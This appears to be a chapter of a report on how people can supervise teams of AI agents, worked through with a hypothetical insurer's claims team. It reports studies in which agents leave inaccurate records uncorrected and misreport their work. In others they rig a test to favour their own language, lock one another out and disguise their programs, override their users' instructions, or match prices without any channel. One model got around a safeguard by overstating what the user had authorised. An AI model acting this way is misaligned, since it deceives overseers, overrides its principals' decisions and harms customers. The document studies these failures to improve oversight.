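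### Why the teams did worse

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that dividing the work had narrowed what each agent considered. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that searched the web or projected revenue only did their assigned tasks. Subagents tended to ignore a constraint if the manager agent did not write it into their subtask.

In one run of the news task, an agent listed minimising misinformation as a goal in its documentation, but another agent's ranking code put the articles with the highest misinformation scores at the top. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, compared with 20% in a single agent's run. The code looks more like a misunderstanding than a choice of profit over truth, because the same order would have been right for a list of articles to fact-check. A single agent writing both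 parts would have been more likely to notice the contradiction.

Some agents noticed problems but could not get the team to act on them. In the consultancy, agents busy with their subtasks ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the colleagues who had sent them. Others responded to a harmful suggestion by adding a caveat, and the proposal included both. The software team was too deferential. One coder devised a method that maximised misinformation and asked the coder in charge of ranking to approve it. The second coder had already built a more balanced method but approved the new one without mentioning this. Such a review can be worse than none if it leads the other agents to check their own work less carefully.

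A simulation in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* went wrong in a similar way. Five agents ran a service company after an outage at a customer's site. The finance agent described the cause without naming the decision behind it, the engineering agent left out a little more, and the operations agent updated the work order to match. All five then received clear evidence of the cause, but none corrected the record. The billing system showed the compensation clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough for the customer to qualify for a credit.

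A single agent kept the record accurate in the same scenario. The experiment was informal, and its author tried several scenarios before finding one in which the group failed, so it gives little evidence of how common the problem is. But several of the earlier scenarios did not produce the failure because every agent could read the same memo, so sharing the memo with all agents may be a simple remedy.

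### Newer models and possible remedies

Better training sometimes solves the problem. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the sepsis task it fell from 0.15 to 0.01. On the news task, single agents and teams both recommended less misinformation than before, by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14.

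OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly and so barely functioned as a team. Anthropic's constitution may also be the wrong standard for another company's models, so the researchers also graded the GPT proposals against OpenAI's published rules. They found a gap in only some scenarios, including the bank's.

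*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up by the same research group, tested five newer Claude models on the two software tasks, with teams of one project manager and eight coders. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap between teams and a single agent on the sepsis task, where the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for its teams' programs. On the news task it had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a model that works well in one team will work well in another.

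Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on the patient records supplied for the task, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they discovered this. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap on the news task, and the 16% could be due to chance. The researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them, so even the 84% figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

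Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not help enough either.

Two measures worked best together. Before dividing the work, the project manager wrote a safety document for the whole team. It also put one coder in charge of the safety of the entire program, with permission to change any file. With both measures, the teams matched a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of it for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

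This is the best evidence so far on how to preserve a group's limits, but it comes from one family of models. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one. An insurer would have to decide for itself how to balance cost against caution.

### When two teams give opposite orders

Putting one agent in charge works only inside a team. Anthropic tested what can happen when instructions from different people conflict. Three agents had to rewrite the same server software, each in a different language, so at most one could succeed. Anthropic modelled the situation on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run.

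The agents locked one another out of the server, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. Whether they stopped depended on the model. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter in some other way. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one agent shut out the others or did not end at all. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In some Mythos runs, however, one agent first won by force, then undid the damage and made peace.

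A truce may still be a bad outcome for the organisation. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which of three languages performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents had made a decision that belonged to the three people who instructed them. In other runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene, which is what a supervisor should want.

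No agent in this experiment could have worked out which language the company preferred, because nobody had decided. Supervisors therefore have to reconcile their instructions before the agents start. Suppose the insurer's fraud team has an agent that freezes payments to any bank account the customer changed in the past month, while the claims manager has one that must pay within five days. Both rules are reasonable, but the two agents could repeatedly freeze and release the same payment. The two managers should agree on which rule takes precedence and put the same sentence in both specifications.

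They could see where they need to have this conversation by listing which teams' agents can change which systems. Anthropic did not test this remedy, but it takes little effort, and more capable agents can't replace it.

### Finished work that users did not accept

Even one agent with one clear instruction can complete a task in a way that its user rejects. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call this a delegation failure. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They excluded cases in which the agent was incapable of the task, and found 6,623 instances of agents behaving in ways users had not expected.

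The most common complaint, at 15%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. In 13% of instances the agent ignored an explicit instruction, in 12% it departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, and in 10% it misreported what it had done. Another 7.5% involved work outside the task. For example, one user wanted advice on a document, but the agent began rewriting it.

These are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often each failure happens. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users written examples and asked which failures they had encountered, the resulting ranking had almost no relation to the one from Reddit. Only 42 of the Reddit instances concerned the way an agent delegated to subagents, so the study is mainly about people delegating to agents. Survey participants expected the more serious failures, such as an agent bypassing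 a security control, to be harder to notice.

In the posts, users also complained 276 times that an agent had taken a consequential step without asking permission, and 81 times that it had asked unnecessarily. The survey participants rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, but someone supervising a whole group of agents may mind them more.

Asked how they would respond to a failure, participants most often proposed changing their instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term measures. One participant, who had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the work by hand, now writes explicit boundaries for each task and inspects the changes directly instead of trusting the agent's summary.

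Explicit boundaries are probably becoming more effective. The share of complaints about agents that ignored instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests, also reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints. In rare cases, however, Anthropic caught the model getting around a safeguard, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

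### A delegation brief for the claims team

A delegation brief is the document the orchestrator uses to write its subtasks. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose that delegation transfer authority and responsibility along with the task. The brief below does this for the insurer. It adds a fifth agent to check the team's work, and the last column shows whether anyone has tested each part.

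| Part | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Pay each customer what the policy covers as soon as the facts are clear. Five days is a target and never a reason to reject a claim. | Reasonable practice |
| Limit on payments | STOP before paying more than 5,000 dollars. Go ahead once the claims manager approves. Until then, hold the payment and work on other claims. | Format tested |
| Limit on rejections | STOP before rejecting a claim. Go ahead once the claims manager approves. Until then, ask the customer for anything that is missing. | Format tested |
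| Limit on records | STOP before changing a record from an earlier claim. Go ahead once the records team approves. Until then, report the discrepancy. | Format tested |
| Copying | Put all three limits, word for word, into every subtask and every handoff. | Partly tested |
| Responsibility | Every agent receives this brief. The checking agent is responsible for checking the result as a whole and may hold any payment or return any claim. | Tested on software tasks |
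| Priority | If goals conflict, put the policy terms first, then accuracy, then speed, then cost. | Reasonable practice |
| Other teams | A freeze by the fraud team overrides the five-day target. | Reasonable practice |
| Asking a human | Ask the claims manager if documents disagree about an amount, if no rule covers the case, or if another team's agent reverses an action. | Asking tested, these conditions untested |

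The wording of the limits follows the four items that Sun and colleagues added to their handoffs. They found that limits work when they arrive intact, but did not test whether a real orchestrator would copy them intact through several levels of subagents. Because the wording never changes, the insurer can use ordinary software to check each subtask for the three limits and stop any agent from starting if its prompt lacks them, rather than rely on the orchestrator.

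The checking agent corresponds to the coder in charge of safety in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues. That coder could run the finished program on synthetic patient records and count the missed cases. The insurer's agent needs a comparable test, such as a set of old claims whose correct outcomes the manager knows, and access to the original documents.

Nobody has shown that ranking a group's goals changes what the group does. The sepsis teams had two goals they could not both meet, and the researchers did not test whether ranking them would have helped. The manager should still rank the group's goals, because otherwise the agents will choose which goal comes first. The order above also gives the manager a standard for judging afterwards whether a decision was wrong.

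The conditions for asking a human have two weaknesses. The first is that an agent can ask only about a problem it has noticed. On the sepsis task, telling coders to report safety concerns to the project manager did not close the gap, possibly because so few of them tested the whole program. The second is that answering questions takes the human manager's time. The manager already spends five hours a day approving large payments and rejections. If one in ten of the day's 400 claims also raised a question that took six minutes to answer, that would add four hours.

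## Deciding how many agents one person can supervise

The claims manager now has nine hours of approvals and questions from only five agents to fit into a day. One person could supervise many more agents if each worked alone for hours and then needed a minute's attention, and fewer if each asked something every few minutes. More than twenty years ago, robotics researchers turned this observation into a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once.

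### The fan-out formula

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, built the formula from two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. While one robot works alone, the person has time to attend to NT/IT others. Counting the first robot as well gives:

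fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. In those 12 minutes the supervisor can help six other agents, so one person can keep seven agents working. This leaves the supervisor no spare time, because seven agents at 2 minutes each fill the 14-minute cycle.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied the control of uncrewed aircraft at MIT, added the time a machine spends waiting for its operator (WT):

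fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each interaction involves 2 minutes of waiting, the result falls from seven agents to four. An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy, has not noticed the request, or has to remember what the agent was doing. The formula treats all of this waiting as time the supervisor cannot give to other agents. That is correct when the supervisor is rereading the agent's plan, but not when the supervisor is helping another agent, so four is a cautious estimate.

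Neglect time varies widely between tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. A user who needs 45 seconds to check 45 seconds of work can supervise two agents. Neglect times seem to be rising, though. Human turns per task at Anthropic fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025, according to a summary of the staff study *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*.

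### When agents affect one another

The formula assumes that each machine needs the same amount of attention no matter how many others are running. When agents work as a group, the supervisor often has to read what other agents did before answering one agent's question. If each additional agent adds 15 seconds to every interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from seven to five, even without any waiting time.

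It also assumes that a delay holds up only the agent that is waiting. If the insurer's orchestrator waits 10 minutes for an answer and its three subagents cannot continue without it, the four agents lose a total of 40 minutes of work. Copies of an agent also tend to get stuck at the same time. When the insurer changes the wording of its storm cover, every copy of the assessment agent may ask about the new clause that morning. In that case, the average rate of requests is a poor guide to the manager's workload.

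The most dangerous assumption is that someone can tell when an agent's performance has dropped. The agent that misread 1,900 dollars as 9,100 would not have stopped to ask for help. If an organisation measures neglect time as the time until an agent stops, it will record a long neglect time for an agent that keeps working after a mistake, and will overestimate how many such agents one person can supervise.

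An orchestrator can let one person supervise more agents by answering its subagents' questions itself, but that person then depends on the orchestrator to recognise which questions it should not answer.

### A queue of approvals

Approvals are easier to plan for, because an organisation can count them. Suppose 40 coding agents each make six approval requests an hour, and a person needs 90 seconds to read each one properly. Together the agents make 240 requests an hour, which would take one person six hours to read.

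One person can read 40 requests in an hour. If the 40 agents wait for an answer to each request, each gets one approval an hour instead of six, and together they do about as much work as seven agents that never have to wait. If the person clicks through all 240 requests to keep the agents moving, that leaves 15 seconds for each one.

Even six reviewers would fall behind, since requests arrive irregularly and a reviewer with no spare time cannot catch up after a busy spell. The simplest model in queueing theory, which assumes that requests arrive at random and reading times vary widely, gives an idea of how much spare time reviewers need. If a request takes 90 seconds to read on average, it waits an average of 90 seconds before a reviewer who is busy half the time starts reading it. The average wait rises to 6 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and to almost half an hour at 95%.

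The organisation can reduce the reading in several ways:

| Arrangement | Items to read per hour | Reading time per hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every request | 240 | 6 hours | Takes more than six people |
| Approve only the riskiest tenth | 24 | 36 minutes | Mistakes elsewhere go ahead |
| Group requests in fives, at 4 minutes a batch | 48 | 3 hours 12 minutes | Agents wait for a batch to fill |
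| Read a random tenth afterwards | 24 | 36 minutes | Cannot prevent a one-off mistake |

Requiring approval for fewer actions saves the most time without giving up prevention, provided the organisation has correctly decided which actions need it. Batching requests saves time only on the reading they share, such as the background to a task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that an agent finish one logical unit of work before presenting all its changes together, because a person can judge related actions better side by side. Batching unrelated requests would mainly make it easier to approve most of them without reading them.

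Sampling works well for mistakes that recur. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of actions has a 90% chance of seeing a mistake at least once by the time the agents have made it 22 times. For a mistake that happens once, the chance is 10%, and the reviewer would see it only after the damage was done. If one person approved the riskiest tenth of actions and sampled 5% of the rest, the reading would take about 52 minutes of every hour, leaving about eight minutes to investigate anything.

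### One commander and a hundred robots

Some people have supervised far larger groups than these calculations suggest. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker conclude that one person can. They studied a US military research programme in which drones and ground robots searched a mock town for information and targets. At the final exercise, in November 2021, one commander at a time directed the swarm using a virtual-reality headset.

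The commander rarely steered individual robots. The team had written mission plans beforehand and refined them in a simulator. During the mission, the commander loaded a plan and triggered its phases as conditions allowed. To respond to something new, the commander chose a prepared tactic, such as surveying a building, from a menu. Software picked suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. Robots with low batteries swapped places with others, and disabled drones flew back to the launch area and landed. Sample screens show 69 vehicles but only five active tactics, so the number of tactics may be a better measure of what the commander had to supervise than the number of vehicles.

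Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from wearable sensors and a noise meter. Neural networks converted signals such as heart-rate variability and posture into scores for mental, auditory, speech and physical workload, and a separate model scored visual workload. The average of these scores was updated every five seconds, and 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders were overloaded frequently but briefly. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates showed overload, about half an hour out of 17 hours, and the commanders still completed their missions.

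The measure may understate the strain because it averages five kinds of workload, so a commander who was thinking hard while still and silent could receive a normal score. The researchers had also trained the networks on a different task, a simulation of remotely piloting an aircraft. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so a newcomer might have managed much less. Other people on site changed the batteries and revived disabled drones.

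An insurer could borrow the idea of prepared tactics to replace hundreds of small decisions with one. After a storm, the claims manager might select a plan under which the agents ask every customer in the affected area for photographs, hold all payments for a day and refer disputes about the cause of damage to a specialist.

The figure of 100 robots per supervisor does not carry over to AI agents. The robots used a fixed library of tactics that engineers had tested, whereas an AI agent can invent a method during the task. The commander could see each robot's location and remaining battery, and heard an announcement when a tactic failed, but no such announcement follows when an agent assesses a claim wrongly. A lost robot also did not usually change the information the other 99 used, while a bad summary can mislead other agents in a group of language-model agents.

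### Approving without reading

An interaction time of 90 seconds is realistic only if people keep reading for 90 seconds. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them.

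The 93% approval rate does not prove that users are tired, because perfectly attentive users would approve the same share if 93% of requests were harmless. Only a test with known errors could distinguish fatigue from careful approval. But when users approve almost every request, they have an obvious reason to stop reading them, and many turn the requests off.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, provides evidence of this. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who have reached 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust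 in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks.

This may be a sensible way to supervise code, but the figures do not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Their agents do more between human messages, so there is more to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that manual approval is the default, and that part of the shift may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

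For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers experienced with coding agents in the summer of 2025. The developers supervised by setting limits before a task, working out a plan with the agent, occasionally watching it work, and reviewing the result. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it ran. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already broken the work into small tasks that finished quickly.

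Reviewing took the most effort, and the developers had found four ways to shorten it:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone could read. The shortcuts are still risky, especially the last, which reduces scrutiny where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer ran two agents on the same question and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both agents run on the same model.

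Shortcuts in reviewing also inflate fan-out. If the supervisor of the 12-minute agents skims each result in 30 seconds instead of reading it for 2 minutes, the formula gives 25 agents instead of seven, even though the agents are no better. Corrections lower fan-out, because developers felt they had to review all the code again after each fix in case the agent had changed something else. Two rounds of corrections could triple the interaction time.

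Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the researchers, and most had generous budgets and good tools. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks. One developer still read and approved every line for serious work. People who supervise long tasks with fewer resources probably have a harder time.

### Losing the skill to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who takes over only when an automatic system fails gets little practice at the work, yet has to handle its hardest cases. As the system becomes more reliable, the operator gets less practice and is less prepared to take over.

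Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on their supervisors: "Oversight degrades the overseer." A claims manager who used to assess claims knows what a plausible repair quote looks like. After three years of approving an agent's assessments, the manager may have lost that knowledge, and a successor who never assessed a claim may not acquire it. Anthropic's staff study raised the same concern about engineers, who need technical skill to oversee Claude but may lose it by relying on Claude too much.

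Losing expertise would also reduce the number of agents a person can supervise. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People still made most of the planning decisions, and those with more expertise in the subject got more work out of the agent per instruction. A supervisor who knows less about the work would therefore have to step in more often or accept worse results.

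Mitchell and colleagues identify a further danger in training models on users' approvals. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, the next model will produce more such summaries, and mistakes will be even harder for users to notice.

It is still uncertain how much skill supervisors of agents lose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Some of that research concerns people who wrote essays with a chatbot or used older kinds of automation. Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people judge a search engine's results, whereas with an agent they are asked to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is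 a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it isn't evidence that people will fail to adapt.

Better explanations from agents would also help, but they would not make a tired supervisor more attentive. Mitchell and colleagues therefore combine changes to the software with changes to the job. They recommend breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and approvers who do not benefit from saying yes. They also suggest that supervisors record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, so that it does not influence them.

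Most of these measures take time. If the claims manager spent two minutes estimating the damage before opening each of the day's 20 large payments, the estimates would take 40 minutes. The manager would supervise fewer claims, but each approval would include an independent judgement.

### Anthropic's own staff

The most detailed picture of people supervising many agents comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, agents in employees' interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. They identify human attention as the bottleneck. In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents in Claude sessions spent 80% of the time waiting for a person.

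Employees responded with what the study calls meta-work, or work on managing agents. Its share of their interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. These figures are shares of sessions, not of working time. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, an automatic classifier read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats and picked out those about tasks such as writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing for other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. The measure therefore includes sessions spent building tools but leaves out time employees spend reading an agent's work without opening a new session.

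Wilmers and colleagues also calculated how long it would take employees, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent 40 hours reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. Engineers therefore have to choose what to read, although nobody needs to read every word and much of the output may be code that tests can check.

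Agents are little help in deciding which requests to handle first. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a cut finger. Hochstein relates this to older research on teamwork between people and machines, which found that a good team member needs some idea of what the others are doing and when to interrupt them. Until agents get better at judging when to interrupt, an organisation should sort their requests by facts that software can check, such as the amount of money involved and the time left before a payment goes out.

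Hochstein also points out that the study does not examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost very little, and a session also waits while its owner is at lunch. The 80% figure is therefore not a reason for employees to approve things faster. Anthropic is unusual in other ways too. It sells the product it is studying, tripled in size within a year, and has not released the underlying data. Its employees may be among the first to face a common problem, but few insurers will produce 424 hours of reading per person per week.

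### Sizing the claims manager's job

The insurer should start with the amount of work that reaches the manager rather than the number of agents. If the team still handled 400 claims a day, running ten copies of the assessment agent instead of one would make approvals arrive faster but wouldn't add any.

To leave time for problems, the insurer could limit approvals and questions to six hours of an eight-hour day, down from the current nine hours. Suppose half of the 30 daily rejections involve customers who have not sent every document. If the agents kept those claims open and asked again for the missing documents instead of proposing a rejection, the manager would save an hour and a half. Suppose also that half of the 40 questions come in groups of four with the same answer. The manager could answer each group once and save another hour and a half.

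| Task | Now | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve large payments | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Approve rejections | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Answer questions | 4 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Total | 9 hours | 6 hours |

The remaining two hours would be enough to watch the smaller payments, investigate anything unusual and assess a few claims by hand to stay in practice. But if a storm doubled the number of claims, the six hours would become twelve, and the insurer would need a second trained person or a daily limit on how many claims the agents process.

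## Making the group's behaviour understandable

The claims manager now has two hours a day to investigate anything unusual, but even a complete record may not explain a decision. The reasons for one payment may be spread across four agents' traces, mixed in with the reasons for hundreds of other payments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats recording what happened and establishing why as separate problems. It also warns against blaming the last visible error, which may only be the point where somebody noticed the problem.

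### One wrong payment, four sensible traces

A thief takes a customer's bicycle, which cost 2,600 dollars, from her hallway. Her policy pays at most 500 dollars for a bicycle unless she has listed it separately, which she did two years ago. The insurer pays her 500 dollars. It has not yet added the checking agent, so four agents handle the claim:

| Agent | What it could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
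| Intake | The claim form and the receipt | Summarised the theft and the price, and noted that the customer described the bicycle as listed |
| Orchestrator | The intake agent's summary | Asked for a valuation under the policy, leaving out the customer's remark because the policy record would settle the point |
| Assessment | The orchestrator's request and the current policy record | Found no listed bicycle and proposed 500 dollars |
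| Payments | The proposal | Paid 500 dollars and explained the limit to the customer |

A manager who read any one of these traces would probably approve of it. The payment was too small to need a signature, and it was not a rejection. Telling the agents to ask the manager whenever two documents disagreed might not have helped either, because no agent saw both the claim form and the policy record.

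To find the cause, the manager has to work backwards from the letter to the customer. The letter cites the limit for unlisted bicycles, which came from the assessment agent's proposal. The proposal relies on a policy record created last spring, when the customer moved house. A search for her name brings up an older record, for her previous address, that lists the bicycle. The software that created the new record had failed to copy her list of valuables. Her remark on the claim form looks important only once the manager knows this.

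The cause was outside all four traces because no agent had opened the old record. Three agents could still have prevented the mistake. The intake agent could have looked for proof of the listing, the orchestrator could have passed on the remark, and the assessment agent could have searched for earlier records. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several explanations of one failure can be valid at once, even if they name different agents, because a task can often be done correctly in more than one way.

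*AUDITA* (2026) found shared causes even where researchers had deliberately introduced only one fault. The agents were solving school mathematics problems, and the researchers had predicted that joint causes would be rare. But the agent that combined the answers usually had a duty that, if performed, would have caught the error, so naming only the agent that made the error left out a second cause in almost every incident. In the bicycle case, the insurer had given no agent the duty to check for older records, so it should assign that duty and repair the software rather than look for a culprit.

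### From one trace to the whole group

One agent's trace is the best place to check whether that agent followed its instructions. The manager can see what text the agent had, which tools it used and what they returned. The trace doesn't show what other agents knew, and opening more traces only partly helps. Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agents running in seven windows. The windows don't show how a decision in one affects the work in another. Adomaitis would borrow from strategy games, in which a player can view the whole map and then zoom in on the part that needs attention.

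A graph of the claims team would show each agent as a point and each message or delegated task as an arrow. The manager could see that everything the assessment agent learns about a customer comes through the orchestrator, so a remark might get lost there. The graph would also show an agent that another agent had started without telling anyone. However, the manager could not tell from the graph that a remark was missing, because complete and incomplete messages would have the same arrow.

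Agents can also influence one another without sending messages. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. A graph of their messages would then have had no arrows, so the insurer's graph should also include an arrow whenever one agent reads something that another agent wrote in the claims database.

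Group measures are taken across all the agents, such as how many objections they raise per hour, how often two of them do the same work, or how suddenly they start making the same choice. These measures can reveal a fault that looks harmless in each case. If payments at the 500-dollar bicycle limit rose from 3 a week to 14 after the software change, the manager would have a reason to investigate before any customer complained.

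Supervisors should watch especially for sudden convergence when the agents are copies of the same model. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a computer game together, 18 of them gave the same name to their separate working copies of the code. In another experiment, agents competed to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Someone reading one agent's trace would have seen a program repeatedly trying to submit its job, while a count of requests per hour would have shown the excessive volume.

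Measures need interpreting, though. In later versions of the game experiment, groups of up to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, and Anthropic counted how many of their proposed changes ended up in the shared program. Groups of 80 running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because the agents stayed out of one another's files. Measuring how much code the agents shared showed that the higher completion rate didn't reflect better teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 did well on both measures, and its games, like the others', were poor.

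A high message count can be just as misleading, because busy agents may only be repeating themselves. Adomaitis describes a group that worked on a large program for two weeks and fell into loops whenever every intermediate result had to be perfect before the next step. To detect such repetition, the insurer could count how often the same claim returns to the same agent, and compare each week with an ordinary one. A sudden rise in similar decisions may still be correct after a storm.

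Software can help the manager move between these views. Search works when the manager already knows what to look for, such as letters that mention unlisted items. Clustering, which groups similar texts automatically, could gather the 14 bicycle letters even if nobody suspected a problem, but a mistake that happened only once would not form a group. Summaries save the most reading but are the riskiest option, because a summarising tool might drop the customer's remark for the same reason the orchestrator did.

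Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) point out in *CoLFA* that compressing or filtering a trace may remove details that an investigation needs. Their method removes repetition instead. It keeps a separate entry for each important step and replaces repeated passages with references to the earlier ones. It also shortens very long reasoning and tool results, so a long trace still loses some text, but the method marks each cut. The insurer should at least demand that every sentence in a summary link to the original text, so that the manager can check a few at random.

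### Facts that only one agent holds

Agents in a discussion can lose a fact even when no summary leaves it out. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts all four agents shared favoured the worse option. Other facts, each known to only one agent, made the other option better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

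Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from chance. When Anthropic gave a single agent all the facts, the agent was right almost every time. The models could evaluate the evidence, but most of the groups failed to combine it.

Research on human groups has found the same pattern. People either never mention what only they know, or mention it and give up once a consensus forms. A supervisor who has the agents' traces can tell these two failures apart by checking whether the fact appears in a message. An agent that never mentioned its fact needs an instruction to share it, while a group that ignored the fact needs a different way of reaching decisions.

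*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another task, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A supervisor who saw only the two final forecasts would have had no reason to doubt them.

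Telling agents to take lone voices more seriously could backfire. In a related Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents that believed every lone voice would do worse in this experiment.

The insurer could instead have each agent list its facts and their sources before any discussion. Software could then mark the facts that only one agent holds, and the checking agent could verify those against the original documents. Anthropic did not test this procedure. The procedure would have helped with the bicycle, since the customer's remark would have stayed on the list after the orchestrator left it out of its request.

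### How well failures can be traced

Research on tracing failures took shape in 2025 with two studies. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) catalogued 1,642 runs, which INSEAD's researchers later compared with the problems of human organisations. The paper lists 14 kinds of failure, developed from a close study of 150 traces, in three categories: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The list helps a supervisor recognise what kind of failure occurred, but finding where it occurred is a separate task.

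In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent and step responsible for a multi-agent system's failure. They collected logs of failed runs from 127 systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and step in each log. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and accuracy fell as logs grew longer.

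The "right step" has an exact definition. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success, and where several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In symbols, the step to find is

i* = min { i : Δ(i) = 1 }

where Δ(i) is 1 if correcting step i would have rescued the run, and 0 otherwise. The rule guarantees a single answer, but the answer can be unfair. In the bicycle claim it might select the intake agent, because a search for older records at that point would have rescued the claim. Yet the intake agent's job was only to read the form.

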